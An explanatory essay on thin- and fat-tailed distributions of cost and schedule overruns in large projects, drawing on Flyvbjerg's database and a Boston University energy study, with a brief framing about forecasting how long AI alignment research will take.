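# Thin and fat tails in project overruns, and where alignment research belongs

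## What does it mean for cost overruns to have a thin or a fat tail?

A cost overrun is the amount by which a project's final cost exceeds its estimate. Researchers have gathered estimated and actual costs for thousands of finished projects, from roads and dams to software systems and Olympic Games, and most types of project overrun on average. The types also differ in how often their worst projects go far beyond the average overrun, and by how much. This difference matters more to a forecaster than the average does. Statisticians describe it by calling a distribution thin-tailed or fat-tailed.

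A solar farm and a nuclear power plant might each be estimated to cost $1 billion. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares 11,011 projects of 23 types. The 41 solar projects cost on average 1% more than estimated, and only one went more than 50% over. The solar farm's sponsor can therefore budget $1.01 billion plus a modest reserve and expect to stay within that total.

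Nuclear plants in the same dataset overran by 120% on average, which would put the second project at $2.2 billion. Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* quotes figures from Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner's book *How Big Things Get Done* showing that about 55% of the plants went more than 50% over budget, and that these plants overran by 204% on average. By subtraction, the other plants must have overrun by about 20%. The project would therefore cost about $3 billion with the average overrun of the first group and about $1.2 billion with that of the other. In the data behind *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), about a fifth of nuclear projects overran by more than 200–300%. A sponsor who set aside $2.2 billion, enough to cover the average overrun, would still run out of money in at least one case in five.

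### Overruns, baselines and the tail

A cost overrun is the actual cost divided by the estimated cost, minus one. *Regression to the Tail* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn, 2020) gives the example of an Olympic Games estimated at $8 billion that cost $12 billion, an overrun of 50%. A project that costs three times its estimate has an overrun of 200%. Schedule overruns are calculated the same way. NASA forecast 12 years for the James Webb Space Telescope and took 19, a schedule overrun of 58%. The telescope's cost overrun was 450%.

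Researchers usually remove inflation before calculating an overrun, which can change the result greatly. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2024) reports that the 1984 Winter Games in Sarajevo had an overrun of 118% in real terms and 1,257% in nominal terms.

Overruns are measured against a baseline estimate, usually the one in force when the sponsor decided to build. The choice of baseline can determine whether a project counts as over budget. London won the 2012 Olympics with an estimate that proved too low, and two years later the budget roughly doubled. The final cost was slightly below the revised budget, and the organisers announced that the Games were under budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measured from the original bid and put the overrun at 76%. A similar dispute arose over the Great Belt and Øresund links in Scandinavia, whose managers wanted to measure from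 a later budget, drawn up after politicians had approved design changes. *Megaprojects and Risk* (2013) defends the earlier baseline, arguing that only the information available at the decision to build can show whether that decision was informed.

Even that moment can be hard to identify. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) points out that the parties sometimes commit themselves well before the formal decision, when estimates are usually lower. An overrun measured from the formal decision then understates how much costs have risen since the real one. The 2026 dataset measures overruns from the final investment decision, which comes late in planning, so its figures are on the conservative side.

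In that dataset, the tail is the projects that overran by 50% or more. This cut-off is a convention. Three numbers then describe each project type: the mean overrun across all its projects, the share of its projects in the tail, and the mean overrun within the tail.

The mean overrun can be badly misleading on its own. IT projects overran by 73% on average, but only 18% of them were in the tail, and those overran by an average of 447%. The tail therefore contributes about 80 percentage points to the mean (18% of 447%), which is more than the entire mean, so the remaining IT projects must have come in somewhat under budget on average. For the Olympics, 76% of Games were in the tail, with a mean overrun there of 200%. Olympic Games are much more likely than IT projects to end up in the tail, but IT projects in the tail have larger overruns on average, relative to their budgets. The share of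 projects in the tail and the fatness of the tail are separate properties, although writers on overruns sometimes use "fat" for both. Strictly, fatness describes how quickly the chance of an overrun falls as its size increases.

### Normal, lognormal and Pareto distributions

Let X be a project's actual cost divided by its estimate, so X = 2 means the project cost twice its estimate. Three distributions for X come up repeatedly in research on overruns.

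The normal distribution is a symmetric bell curve fully determined by its mean and standard deviation. The probability of a value falls extremely fast as it gets further from the mean. In passages Friedemann quotes, Flyvbjerg and Gardner suggest that planners unknowingly assume overruns follow this curve. A planner who learns that projects overrun by 62% on average will tend to expect an overrun of about 62%, which is reasonable only if overruns are normally distributed.

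A variable X has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm is normally distributed. This distribution suits quantities that result from multiplying many factors together. X is always positive, and the distribution stretches much further to the right than to the left. The standard deviation of log X, written σ, determines how far it stretches.

The Pareto distribution applies above some starting value x₀, and has the form

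P(X > x) = (x₀/x)^α

where α is the tail exponent. Doubling x always divides the chance by the same factor, 2^α. With α = 3 that factor is eight, and with α = 1 it is only two, so a lower α means a fatter tail. Charpentier and Flachaire (2019), in *Pareto models for risk management*, note that real distributions follow this form only above a high threshold, which is why researchers typically fit it to the upper part of their data. Notation also varies. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, use α for the exponent of the probability density, which is higher by one, so their 2.3 corresponds to 1.3 here.

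The table below compares three hypothetical curves, one of each kind. In all three, half of the projects cost no more than the estimate (a median of 1), and 10% cost more than twice the estimate.

| Distribution of X | Chance that X exceeds 2 | Chance that X exceeds 4 | Chance that X exceeds 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10% | 0.006% | practically zero |
| Lognormal (σ = 0.54) | 10% | 0.5% | 0.006% |
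| Pareto (α = 2.32) | 10% | 2% | 0.4% |

At twice the estimate the curves agree. At eight times, the Pareto chance is more than 60 times the lognormal one. (The normal curve also implies a 10% chance of a cost below zero, which is one reason to distrust it for this purpose.)

Researchers disagree about whether a lognormal tail counts as fat. In their Olympic study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues follow the statistician Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who holds that a lognormal behaves like a Pareto distribution once σ exceeds 0.4. *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* (2013) treats a lognormal with σ = 1 as not fat-tailed, and uses it to show how easily an analyst can mistake one distribution for the other. When 500 values simulated from that lognormal were plotted in the two standard ways, the upper part of the sample looked convincingly Pareto. On one of those plots, an analyst would need more than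 10,000 observations on average to see the difference clearly, and few project types have close to that many finished projects.

### What α implies for the mean and the variance

For a Pareto distribution, the average of X^k exists only if k is smaller than α. The mean (k = 1) therefore requires an α above 1, and the variance (which depends on k = 2) an α above 2. The case of the mean is easy to follow from its formula:

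mean = x₀ + ∫ (x₀/x)^α dx, with x running from x₀ to infinity

The integral adds up the chances that the cost exceeds each level. If α is above 1, those chances shrink fast enough for the total to be finite, and the mean equals αx₀/(α−1). If α is exactly 1, costs from 2 to 4 add as much to the total as costs from 1 to 2, and costs from 4 to 8 add the same amount again, so the total grows without limit.

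When α is above 2, the mean and variance are both finite, so the average of past projects is a usable forecast, and it improves as more projects are recorded.

When α is above 1 but no higher than 2, the mean is finite and the variance is infinite. The average of past projects still converges on the true mean in theory, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues caution that it often does so too slowly to be useful. A single project can shift the average a lot. Even in the fairly moderate Dutch data of *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013), one tunnel with a 164% overrun raised the average from 14.6% to 16.5%. In a fat-tailed project type, the largest overrun may be many times the tunnel's.

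When α is 1 or lower, the mean is infinite as well. No project costs an infinite amount, but in practice the average of finished projects doesn't settle. It tends to climb as the records grow, because sooner or later a project is extreme enough to pull it up again. The 2020 Olympic study coined the phrase "regression to the tail" for the expectation that a still larger overrun will eventually break the current record. The study also applies the phrase to distributions with an α between 1 and 2.

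### The expected cost of a project that is already over budget

Suppose a project has spent x times its estimate and is still incomplete. A forecaster would like to know the average final cost of projects that get this far. For a Pareto tail, the forecaster can calculate it in two steps.

First, among projects that pass x, the share that also pass some higher value y is (x₀/y)^α divided by (x₀/x)^α, which simplifies to (x/y)^α. This is the Pareto formula again, with the same α and with x as the new starting value. Second, a Pareto distribution that starts at x has a mean of αx/(α−1), by the result above. Hence, for α above 1,

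E(X | X > x) = αx/(α−1)

Charpentier and Flachaire give this formula and one for the expected further excess, x/(α−1). The further excess grows in proportion to x, so the more a project has already overrun, the larger its expected further overrun.

With α = 1.5, a project's expected final cost is three times its cost so far. A project that has reached twice its estimate has an expected final cost of six times the estimate, and if it reaches three times the estimate, the expected final cost rises to nine times. With α = 3, a project at twice its estimate has an expected final cost of three times the estimate. As α approaches 1, the expected final cost increases without limit.

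These expectations are averages, and a few extreme overruns raise them considerably. With α = 1.5, half of the projects that reach twice their estimate finish below about 3.2 times the estimate, and only around one in five exceeds six times. The lower figure is more useful to a sponsor who wants to know the most likely range, but a sponsor who must pay for a whole portfolio of such projects needs the higher one.

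The mean overrun within the tail is the same conditional expectation, with x set at 1.5. IT projects in the tail cost on average 5.47 times their estimates, or about 3.6 times the cut-off. A Pareto tail with an α of roughly 1.4 would give that multiple.

Under a thin tail, by contrast, a larger overrun to date means a smaller expected further overrun. For the normal curve in the table, a project that has reached twice its estimate has an expected final cost of about 2.4 times the estimate, and one that has reached four times has an expected final cost of about 4.2 times. The expected further excess halves, from 0.37 to 0.18 of the original estimate. For the Pareto curve it doubles, from 1.5 to 3.0, and for the lognormal it rises from 0.66 to 0.82. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) states the general result that, as the threshold increases,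 the ratio of the expected final value to the threshold tends to 1 for thin tails and to α/(α−1) for fat ones.

Actuaries call the further excess the expected remaining lifetime. For most adults it shrinks as they age, just as it shrinks for a thin-tailed project as the overrun grows. The exponential distribution divides thin tails from fat ones because its expected further excess stays constant however long one has waited. *Consistency bands for the mean excess function* (2015) uses this property to classify distributions as light-tailed or heavy-tailed.

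The Pareto formula applies only if the tail already follows the Pareto form at x and the forecaster has no better information about the particular project. An engineer who knows that a reactor needs only its final inspection should not use the formula.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Anyone who plans around it needs to estimate how long it will take, and construction projects offer a large record of how estimates of time and cost compare with the results. A fifth of the nuclear projects in *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* took more than twice as long as planned, although the tail for delays was less fat than the tail for costs. No known dataset records overruns in alignment research, so any argument that its tail is thin or fat has to rest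 on which features it shares with the projects on record.

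## Which kinds of project have thin tails, and which have fat ones?

Much of what researchers know about overruns across kinds of project comes from one database. Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor at the University of Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, started it in the 1990s, when he found that nobody had systematically collected the estimates and final costs of large projects. His team took five years to gather the first 258 projects, all in transport. The database now holds more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries, according to the passages of *How Big Things Get Done* that Friedemann reproduces.

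Flyvbjerg and his co-author Gardner list 18 types of project with fat tails and only five without: solar power, wind power, fossil thermal power (plants that burn coal, oil or gas), electricity transmission and roads. IT, nuclear waste storage, the Olympic Games, nuclear power and large hydroelectric dams have the fattest tails, in that order. Airports, defence projects, large buildings, aerospace, tunnels and mines follow. Next come three kinds of railway, and then bridges, oil, gas and water projects, whose tails are the least fat of the 18.

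### Overruns by project type

The table below covers 14 project types. Every column except the last uses figures from the mid-2023 edition of the database. Budzier and Flyvbjerg printed these figures in their 2024 study of the Olympics to compare the Games with 24 other project types.

That edition does not include the mean overrun within the tail, so the last column comes from other sources. The figures for IT and nuclear power come from the book, and the Olympic figure is the average overrun of the 18 Games that overran by more than 50%. Most of the others come from an undated brochure by Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy founded by Flyvbjerg and Budzier that sells forecasts based on the database. The brochure uses an older edition, so its figures cover a somewhat different set of projects from the rest of the row.

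Entries that begin with "over" are lower bounds, calculated from the other columns by assuming that every project within budget hit its estimate exactly and every other project outside the tail overran by the full 50%.

| Project type | Projects | Mean overrun | On or under budget | More than 50% over | Mean overrun in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 23 | 238% | 9% | 48% | over 400% |
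| Olympic Games | 23 | 159% | 0% | 78% | 199% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 3% | 55% | 204% |
| IT | 5,403 | 73% | 59% | 18% | 447% |
| Dams | 334 | 71% | 26% | 35% | 240% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 9% | 42% | over 80% |
| Buildings | 310 | 52% | 29% | 25% | 158% |
| Defence | 132 | 49% | 49% | 18% | over 175% |
| Rail | 540 | 34% | 29% | 25% | 111% |
| Fossil thermal power | 189 | 18% | 44% | 13% | 79% |
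| Roads | 2,250 | 16% | 42% | 9% | 111% |
| Wind power | 82 | 13% | 45% | 7% | – |
| Electricity transmission | 54 | 5% | 63% | 4% | 166% |
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 61% | 0% | – |

The older figure for dams, an overrun of 240%, is probably too high for the newer set of projects. If 35% of projects overran by that much, they alone would add 84 percentage points to the mean, which is only 71%. The brochure's figure for defence, 135%, is too low to be consistent with the newer figures.

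The other 11 types in the 2023 edition mostly fall in the middle. Nuclear decommissioning has a mean overrun of 48%, with 38% of its projects in the tail, while mining has a mean overrun of 27%, with 16% in the tail. Water projects, pipelines, pumped hydro and battery storage all have mean overruns of 15% or less.

Fossil thermal power has a larger share of its projects in the tail (13%) than water does (11%), but Flyvbjerg and Gardner count water among the fat-tailed types and thermal power among the five exceptions. This may be because the thermal plants that overran by at least 50% overran by only 79% on average (last column), so most of them probably did not go far past the cut-off.

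Applying the formula for the mean of a Pareto tail to each of these averages gives a rough α of about 6 for thermal power, 3.5 for roads and for rail, 2.4 for buildings, 2 for nuclear power and the Olympics, and 1.4 for IT. These values are much cruder than fitted ones, because they assume that the Pareto form begins exactly at an overrun of 50%, and a single extreme project can shift them considerably. Their order broadly matches the ranking in the book, but roads and rail have the same value even though the book puts them on opposite sides of the line between thin and fat tails. On these figures, the main difference is that rail projects reach the tail more often than road projects (25% against 9%), while the average overrun within the tail is about the same.

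The figures for some of the safest and riskiest types come from very few projects. Even if 7% of all solar projects belonged in the tail, a sample of 41 would contain none of them about one time in twenty. (One solar project seems to lie almost exactly on the 50% line, as it is counted in the tail in the brochure but not in the 2023 edition.) None of the ten battery projects reached the tail either, but if the true share were 25%, a sample of ten would contain none about as often. The 166% for transmission is probably the average of two projects. Roads are by far the best documented of the five exceptions, and with 2,250 projects their low share in the tail is unlikely to be luck.

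The ranking has also held up as the database has grown. Of the twelve types in both the brochure and the 2023 edition, none moved by more than one place, even though some of their means changed a good deal. The mean for dams fell from 90% to 71%, and the mean for defence rose from 28% to 49%. The two editions share many projects, so this is weaker support than an independent sample would give.

### IT projects

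IT has the strangest profile in the table. IT projects finish on or under budget almost as often as solar farms (59% versus 61%), and several types have a larger share of projects in the tail. Judged only by how often projects exceed their budgets, IT would look like one of the safer types.

Suppose a government department runs 100 IT projects with a budget of $10 million each. At the rates in the table, 82 of them would cost about $745 million in total, against a combined budget of $820 million. The other 18 would cost about $985 million, against a combined budget of $180 million. The department would spend $1.73 billion on a budget of $1 billion, and more than half of that spending would go to those 18 projects.

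*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) compares IT projects with 22 other types. It fits theoretical distributions to the overruns of each type and classifies the types by their tail exponent, α. Only IT had an α of 1 or less, and therefore an infinite mean.

In *When IT Projects Go Wild*, Percival summarizes the study and gives an α of 0.92 for IT. The study covered 11,011 projects, 5,360 of them in IT. About 41% of the IT projects went over budget, and 18% reached the tail, where the average overrun was 453%. The 41% and 18% match the 2023 edition exactly, and the 453% is close to the book's 447%. Percival adds that only nuclear waste storage comes near IT's average overrun in the tail.

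An α of 0.92 is well below the 1.4 that the 453% tail average implies. If 0.92 is right, that average describes only the projects recorded so far and should rise as more are recorded.

Earlier studies of IT are at least consistent with this. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) analysed 1,471 IT projects and found a mean cost overrun of 27%. One project in six was a "black swan", with an average overrun of 200%. The Oxford Global Projects brochure reports a mean overrun of 107% for "IT-led change", with 21% of projects in the tail and an average overrun of 519% among them. The share of extreme projects is roughly one in five or six in both sources, but the averages more than doubled. The samples and definitions also changed, so the fat tail may not account for all of the increase.

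The label "IT" also covers very different kinds of work. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend?*, studied public-sector projects and found that the typical one had no cost overrun at all. But 18% overran by more than 25%, whereas under a thin-tailed distribution nearly 99% of projects should have cost between 30% less and 25% more than budgeted. The share that overran by more than 25% was 20% for management information systems, 24% for standard software and 41% for data management. Each extra year of duration added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk.

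### The Olympic Games

Budzier and Flyvbjerg's 2024 update covers the 23 Olympic Games between 1968 and 2024 for which they found both an estimate and a final cost. The mean overrun is 159% in real terms and the median is 118%. All 23 went over budget, which is true of no other type of project in the database, and 13 cost more than twice their estimates. The smallest overruns were 2%, at Beijing in 2008 and Pyeongchang in 2018. The largest was 720%, at Montreal in 1976. Without Montreal, the mean would be 134%.

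Earlier editions of the same research gave different average overruns for the Games. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* reported 156%, and the 2020 study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues reported 172%, then the highest of any project type on record. Nuclear waste storage has since overtaken the Games, with a mean of 238%. The averages changed partly because early figures for a Games can be far too low. Rio de Janeiro's overrun stood at 51% in 2016, but the 2024 update puts it at 352%. The figure for Paris (115%) was partly an estimate when Budzier and Flyvbjerg published it.

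Recent Games also contribute to the high average. Overruns declined until 2008 but have risen since, and each of the last three Summer Games in the data cost more than twice its budget. Hosts usually set aside 10–15% for unexpected costs. Based on past overruns, a host would have to add 273% to its estimate to have an 80% chance of staying within budget.

Researchers have also revised their estimate of the Olympic tail. Flyvbjerg and colleagues originally fitted a Pareto distribution with an infinite mean to Olympic overruns, but *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* places only IT projects in the infinite-mean group.

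### Energy projects in a second dataset

A Boston University team led by Benjamin Sovacool compiled its own record of energy projects and published it in 2025 in *Beyond economies of scale*. The study covers 662 projects built in 83 countries between 1936 and 2024, according to Power Magazine. They include coal, oil and gas plants, nuclear reactors, hydroelectric dams, wind farms, two kinds of solar plant, transmission lines, bioenergy, geothermal power, hydrogen production and carbon capture. The team left out power plants under 1 megawatt, transmission lines under 10 km and carbon capture projects under 1,000 tons of CO₂ a year, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025).

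More than three-fifths of the projects exceeded their budgets, and the average overrun was 40.6%. Five of the technologies have close counterparts in Flyvbjerg's database:

| Technology | Mean overrun, Oxford database | Mean overrun, Boston University |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% | 102.5% |
| Dams (hydropower only in the Boston data) | 71% | 36.7% |
| Fossil thermal power | 18% | 9.7% |
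| Electricity transmission | 5% | −3.6% |
| Solar power | 1% | −2.2% |

Project types rank in almost the same order in both datasets. Nuclear power has the largest average overrun, followed by dams and then thermal power, while solar and transmission come close to their estimates. The order of solar and transmission differs between the datasets, but only a few percentage points separate them in either. Wind also did well in the Boston study, according to Boston University's announcement. The datasets probably share some projects, particularly nuclear plants, since the world has built only a few hundred. Even so, a separate team chose its own projects and found much the same ranking, so the ranking is less likely to be an accident of how Flyvbjerg's group chose its projects.

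The Boston and Oxford results differ more on the size of the overruns. The Boston averages are lower for all five technologies, and the one for dams is about half the Oxford figure. Part of the gap for dams may arise because the Oxford category includes dams built for purposes other than electricity, and part may come from differences in how the teams measured overruns.

The Boston study also covers technologies missing from the Oxford table. Geothermal projects overran by 20.7% on average. Hydrogen and carbon capture projects also ran over budget, according to CFO Brew's *Energy infrastructure is taking too long and is too expensive* (2025). Balkan Green Energy News' *Investment risk highest for nuclear power, lowest for solar* quotes Sovacool calling the results "a legitimate red flag" about plans for a hydrogen economy. Hydrogen and carbon capture have short records because neither has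 been built at scale for long.

These averages cannot show directly whether a technology's tail is fat, but the totals indicate that projects with larger budgets tended to overrun by a larger percentage. The 662 projects had a combined budget of $812 billion and cost $1.358 trillion, an overrun of about two-thirds, compared with 40.6% for the average project. Day, in *Air Quality News*, reports that the risk of cost escalation was significantly higher above a capacity of 1,561 megawatts, roughly the output of one very large reactor.

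Size may matter less than this threshold suggests. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* describes an earlier study by Sovacool and colleagues that examined each technology separately. Larger dams overran more often and by more, but nuclear plants overran whatever their size. Larger thermal, wind, solar and transmission projects had fewer overruns than smaller ones. A capacity threshold across all technologies could therefore appear partly because many of the very largest plants are dams or nuclear stations.

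### Delays by project type

A forecast of how long research will take calls for data on time, and researchers have published far less on delays than on costs. The best figures are for nuclear power. Flyvbjerg and Gardner report that nuclear plants took 65% longer than planned on average. Oxford Global Projects' *Technical annex OGP nuclear power reference classes* breaks the record down by reactor design. For pressurised-water reactors, the most common design, it has schedules for 121 projects and costs for 128:

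| Pressurised-water reactors | Schedule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Share that overran | 95% | 97% |
| Median overrun | 40% | 47% |
| Mean overrun | 61% | 95% |

The median delay and median cost overrun are close, so the typical reactor ran over by a similar proportion in time and in money. The means are much further apart, as we would expect if delays have a thinner tail than cost overruns. Boiling-water reactors, the other main design in the annex, had nearly twice the average cost overrun (179%) but almost the same average delay (63%).

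IT projects show a similar gap. The black swans in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's 2011 sample overran by 200% on cost and by almost 70% on schedule. Some individual projects have an even wider gap. The Sydney Opera House overran by 1,400% on cost and by 180% on schedule, taking 14 years instead of five.

Moderate delays, however, may be more common than cost overruns. The typical public-sector IT project in *Overspend?* kept to its budget but took 24% longer than expected. Across the whole Oxford database, in its 2023 edition, about 48% of projects finished on or under budget. Flyvbjerg and Gardner report that only 8.5% met both their cost and schedule targets. If the two figures describe broadly the same projects, more than four in five of those that kept to their budgets were late.

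Energy projects in the Boston study ran nearly two years late on average, according to CFO Brew, though solar and transmission projects often finished early. Day reports that projects delayed by more than 87.5% of their planned duration had markedly higher cost overruns. The longest delays and the largest cost overruns therefore often occurred in the same projects.

The Olympics have almost no schedule overruns. The average overrun was zero until the pandemic postponed the Tokyo Games, and it is now 0.34%. Budzier and Flyvbjerg point out that organisers cannot move the opening date and can do little to reduce the programme, so when something goes wrong they can only spend more.

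## How fat are the fat tails, and how good is the evidence?

The rough values of α given above, about 2 for the Olympics and 1.4 for IT, each came from a single average. For each type, Flyvbjerg's group has also fitted curves to the overruns of individual projects, using 19 Games and 4,677 IT projects.

### Nineteen Olympic Games

Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2020) found both a bid estimate and a final cost for 19 of the 30 Olympic Games held between 1960 and 2016. Taleb fitted the distributions. Thin-tailed ones fitted badly, and the study focuses on the lognormal and the Pareto. The lognormal has σ = 0.533. A Pareto starting at the bottom of the sample has α = 1.2, and one starting at 1.495 times the estimate has α = 1.7.

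Both fitted values of α lie between 1 and 2, which implies a finite mean and an infinite variance. The study's abstract, however, describes the mean as infinite too.

Because the study prints all 19 overruns, anyone can recalculate its results. The table below does so, with costs as multiples of the estimate.

| Fit | Mean, as published | Mean, recalculated | Chance of more than 3 times | Chance of more than 8 times |
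|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 2.69 | 2.70 | 32% | 1% |
| Pareto, α = 1.2 | 8.46 | 6.1 | 27% | 8% |
| Pareto, α = 1.7 | 3.59 | 3.2 | 26% | 5% |
| The 19 Games themselves | 2.72 | 2.72 | 32% | 5% |

The published mean of 8.46 looks like an error. The formula for a Pareto mean, αx₀/(α−1), gives 6.1 with the study's values of 1.199 for α and 1.015 for x₀. The mean of 3.59 is correct for the 16 Games at or above the cut-off, but including the three below it lowers the mean to about 3.2. Flyvbjerg and colleagues put the true mean overrun between 172% and 746%. With these corrections, the upper end falls to about 510%, still three times the lower end.

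The study also gives a 22.4% chance that a Games costs at least three times its estimate. Its stated lognormal parameters imply 32%, and six of the 19 Games cost more than three times their estimates. The study advises cities to ask whether they can accept a 20% risk of a threefold cost, but the risk so far has been closer to one in three.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues used Vuong's test to choose between the lognormal and the Pareto. The test compares how probable each fitted curve makes the observed data, and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. They report that the first comparison favoured the Pareto, but not significantly (p = 0.085). When they repeated the test using only data above the 1.495 cut-off, it favoured neither curve (p = 0.80). When recalculated from the printed overruns, the first comparison slightly favours the lognormal instead.

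Nineteen observations are too few to show which of the two curves is right. The curves differ most in how often they predict a Games like Montreal, which cost 8.2 times its estimate. Under the lognormal, a sample of 19 would include at least one Games above eight times its estimate about 18% of the time, so Montreal would not be very surprising under either curve.

The values of α are uncertain for the same reason. The standard error of a fitted α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of observations, or about 0.3 for the first Pareto curve and 0.4 for the second. The 95% ranges are roughly 0.7 to 1.7 and 0.9 to 2.6, so the data are compatible with an infinite mean and also with a finite variance. Ranges this wide allow only a loose comparison with forest fires (α = 1.2) and deaths in terrorist attacks (1.4), which Flyvbjerg and colleagues place in the same class as the Games.

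### Fitting the tail for IT

The sample for IT is almost 250 times larger. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* covers projects completed between 2002 and 2014, with a total cost of $56.5 billion. The median project's cost equaled its sponsors' estimate, and the mean cost was 1.8 times the estimate.

The largest overrun relative to budget was on a small job to customise workflow software, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. This job alone adds about six percentage points to the mean overrun of 80%, although it accounts for a trivial part of total spending. Spending was also concentrated, with the most expensive project costing $8.7 billion, about 15% of the sample's total.

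Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted the tail in five steps. (The values of α below are one lower than the published exponents.)

1. They fitted a Pareto curve to every project that went over budget, which gave α = 2.2.
2. They tried every possible starting point and kept the one with the smallest gap between the curve and the data. The best starting point was twice the estimate, where α falls to 1.3. About 500 projects lie above it.
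3. They drew 5,000 random resamples from the data and repeated the fit on each. The average α was 1.35, with a standard deviation of 0.20.
4. They tested whether the data could plausibly have come from the fitted curve. The Pareto passed two versions of this test (p = 0.18 and 0.27), and the lognormal failed both (p = 0.02 and 0.03).
5. They compared the two curves directly with Vuong's test, which strongly favoured the Pareto (p < 0.001).

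The evidence against a lognormal is therefore much better for IT than for the Olympics. However, the direct comparison in the last step covers all projects that went over budget, and the fitted α for that group was 2.2. It therefore supports a Pareto shape, but not specifically an α of 1.3.

The 500 or so projects above the starting point are about 11% of the sample. The study reports 26.5%, which seems to be their share of the projects that overran.

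A mixture of thin-tailed groups with different spreads can look like a single fat tail. This might happen if sponsors estimate small jobs less carefully than large ones. Flyvbjerg and colleagues checked for this by splitting the sample by size, type, duration and source, and the groups' tails did not differ significantly in any comparison. So small jobs like the $1,500 one do not seem to be producing the fat tail by themselves.

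### Is the mean for IT infinite?

The answer depends heavily on the cut-off. With a cut-off of twice the estimate, α is 1.3 and the mean is finite. α tends to fall as the cut-off rises, and is below 1 for cut-offs between 7.1 and 18.8 times the estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded from this part of the tail that an average overrun for IT "does not exist".

That conclusion relies on few projects. If the α of 1.3 held throughout the tail, only about 95 projects would have cost more than 7.1 times their estimates. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the study's plot shows more projects beyond ten times the estimate than the curve predicts. With around 100 projects, the standard error of α is about 0.1, so it is hard to tell whether α is slightly below or slightly above 1.

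Percival reports an α of 0.92 from the later comparison of 23 project types, which also implies an infinite mean. But the two studies share many projects and several researchers, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

The two values have different consequences for someone planning a large number of IT projects. With α = 1.3, projects that pass twice their estimate cost 8.7 times the estimate on average. A planner could in principle budget for that, but would learn the average slowly, because halving the typical error in an average takes about 20 times as many projects, compared with four times as many for a thin tail.

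With α = 0.92, going from 500 tail projects to 5,000 would typically raise their average cost by about half, compared with about a tenth if α is 1.3. Real costs have a ceiling, because sponsors eventually cancel the project or run out of money. An infinite mean is best taken to mean that the long-run average depends mostly on where this ceiling lies, which we can't learn from the record of past projects.

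*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* also fits the tail for delays, using the 962 projects with data on time. The resulting α is 2.3, which would make both the mean and the variance of delays finite. The starting point of the fit may explain much of why this tail looks so much thinner than the one for costs. The best starting point for delays was only 1.08 times the planned duration, and costs fitted from a similar starting point had an α of 2.2. The sample for delays is also only a fifth as large as the one for costs, so it had less chance of including extreme cases. For effort, measured on 158 projects, α was 1.6.

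### The dispute over measurement

In 2018 Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui published a critique of the research that began with Flyvbjerg's first sample of 258 transport projects, calling its findings "myths" and "fake news". Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied in a similar tone in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018). All 14 of them had published work that used the data or methods being criticized.

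One dispute was about which budget to measure overruns from. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that using the budget at the decision to build inflates overruns, and preferred the budget at the time of contracting. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors accepted the later budget for judging contractors, but kept the earlier one for judging the decision to build. Overruns still occur when measured from the later budget. In an earlier study by Love that measured from the contract, 55 of 58 Australian transport projects went over.

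The critics also objected that estimates differ too much between countries to compare. The reply was that percentage overruns can be compared even where costs can't. This is only partly convincing, because a percentage removes differences in currency and size but not in how much planning came before the estimate. If sponsors of nuclear plants usually decide to build based on rougher estimates than sponsors of solar farms do, part of the gap in overruns between the two reflects when they decide. Both sides agreed that no international standard sets how detailed an estimate must be at the time of that decision.

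Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui wrote that the sample of 258 projects was not representative and should have had 383. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors correctly replied that the original study had already conceded the first point, and that the size of a large population has almost no effect on the sample size needed. But they also argued that any sample is large enough once a result is statistically significant. Significance tests account only for chance variation, so a biased sample can produce a highly significant wrong answer.

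The critics also accused the group of cherry-picking. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors replied that they had always included every project with valid and reliable data, and that Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui had not identified any violation of this rule. As evidence that others had larger samples, the critics cited five studies of American highways. The projects in those studies cost between $1 million and $5 million on average, compared with $349 million in Flyvbjerg's sample. Two of the studies had deliberately selected projects with overruns.

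The deepest disagreement was about causes. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui attributed overruns to changes in scope and to complexity, and saw no evidence for what Flyvbjerg calls delusion and deception. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors replied that planners know scope tends to change and underestimate it anyway, whether from optimism or to get a project approved. They cited interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs, in which forecasters described "cooking" their numbers to satisfy superiors. They also argued that if errors were honest, estimates should be too high about as often as too low, but 86% of the transport projects went over budget.

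Skewed costs weaken that argument. Suppose a planner honestly estimates the most likely cost, and actual costs follow a lognormal distribution with the σ fitted to the Olympics. About 70% of projects would then exceed their estimates, even without bias. This much skew explains some of the imbalance in transport, but not a share as high as 86%.

IT projects don't fit the behavioural explanation well. They go under budget about as often as they go over, which is the pattern Flyvbjerg and his co-authors would expect from honest error, yet they have the fattest tail of any project type. A general habit of estimating too low therefore doesn't explain why the worst IT projects are so expensive. Conversely, a project type could regularly overrun by 30% and still have a thin tail.

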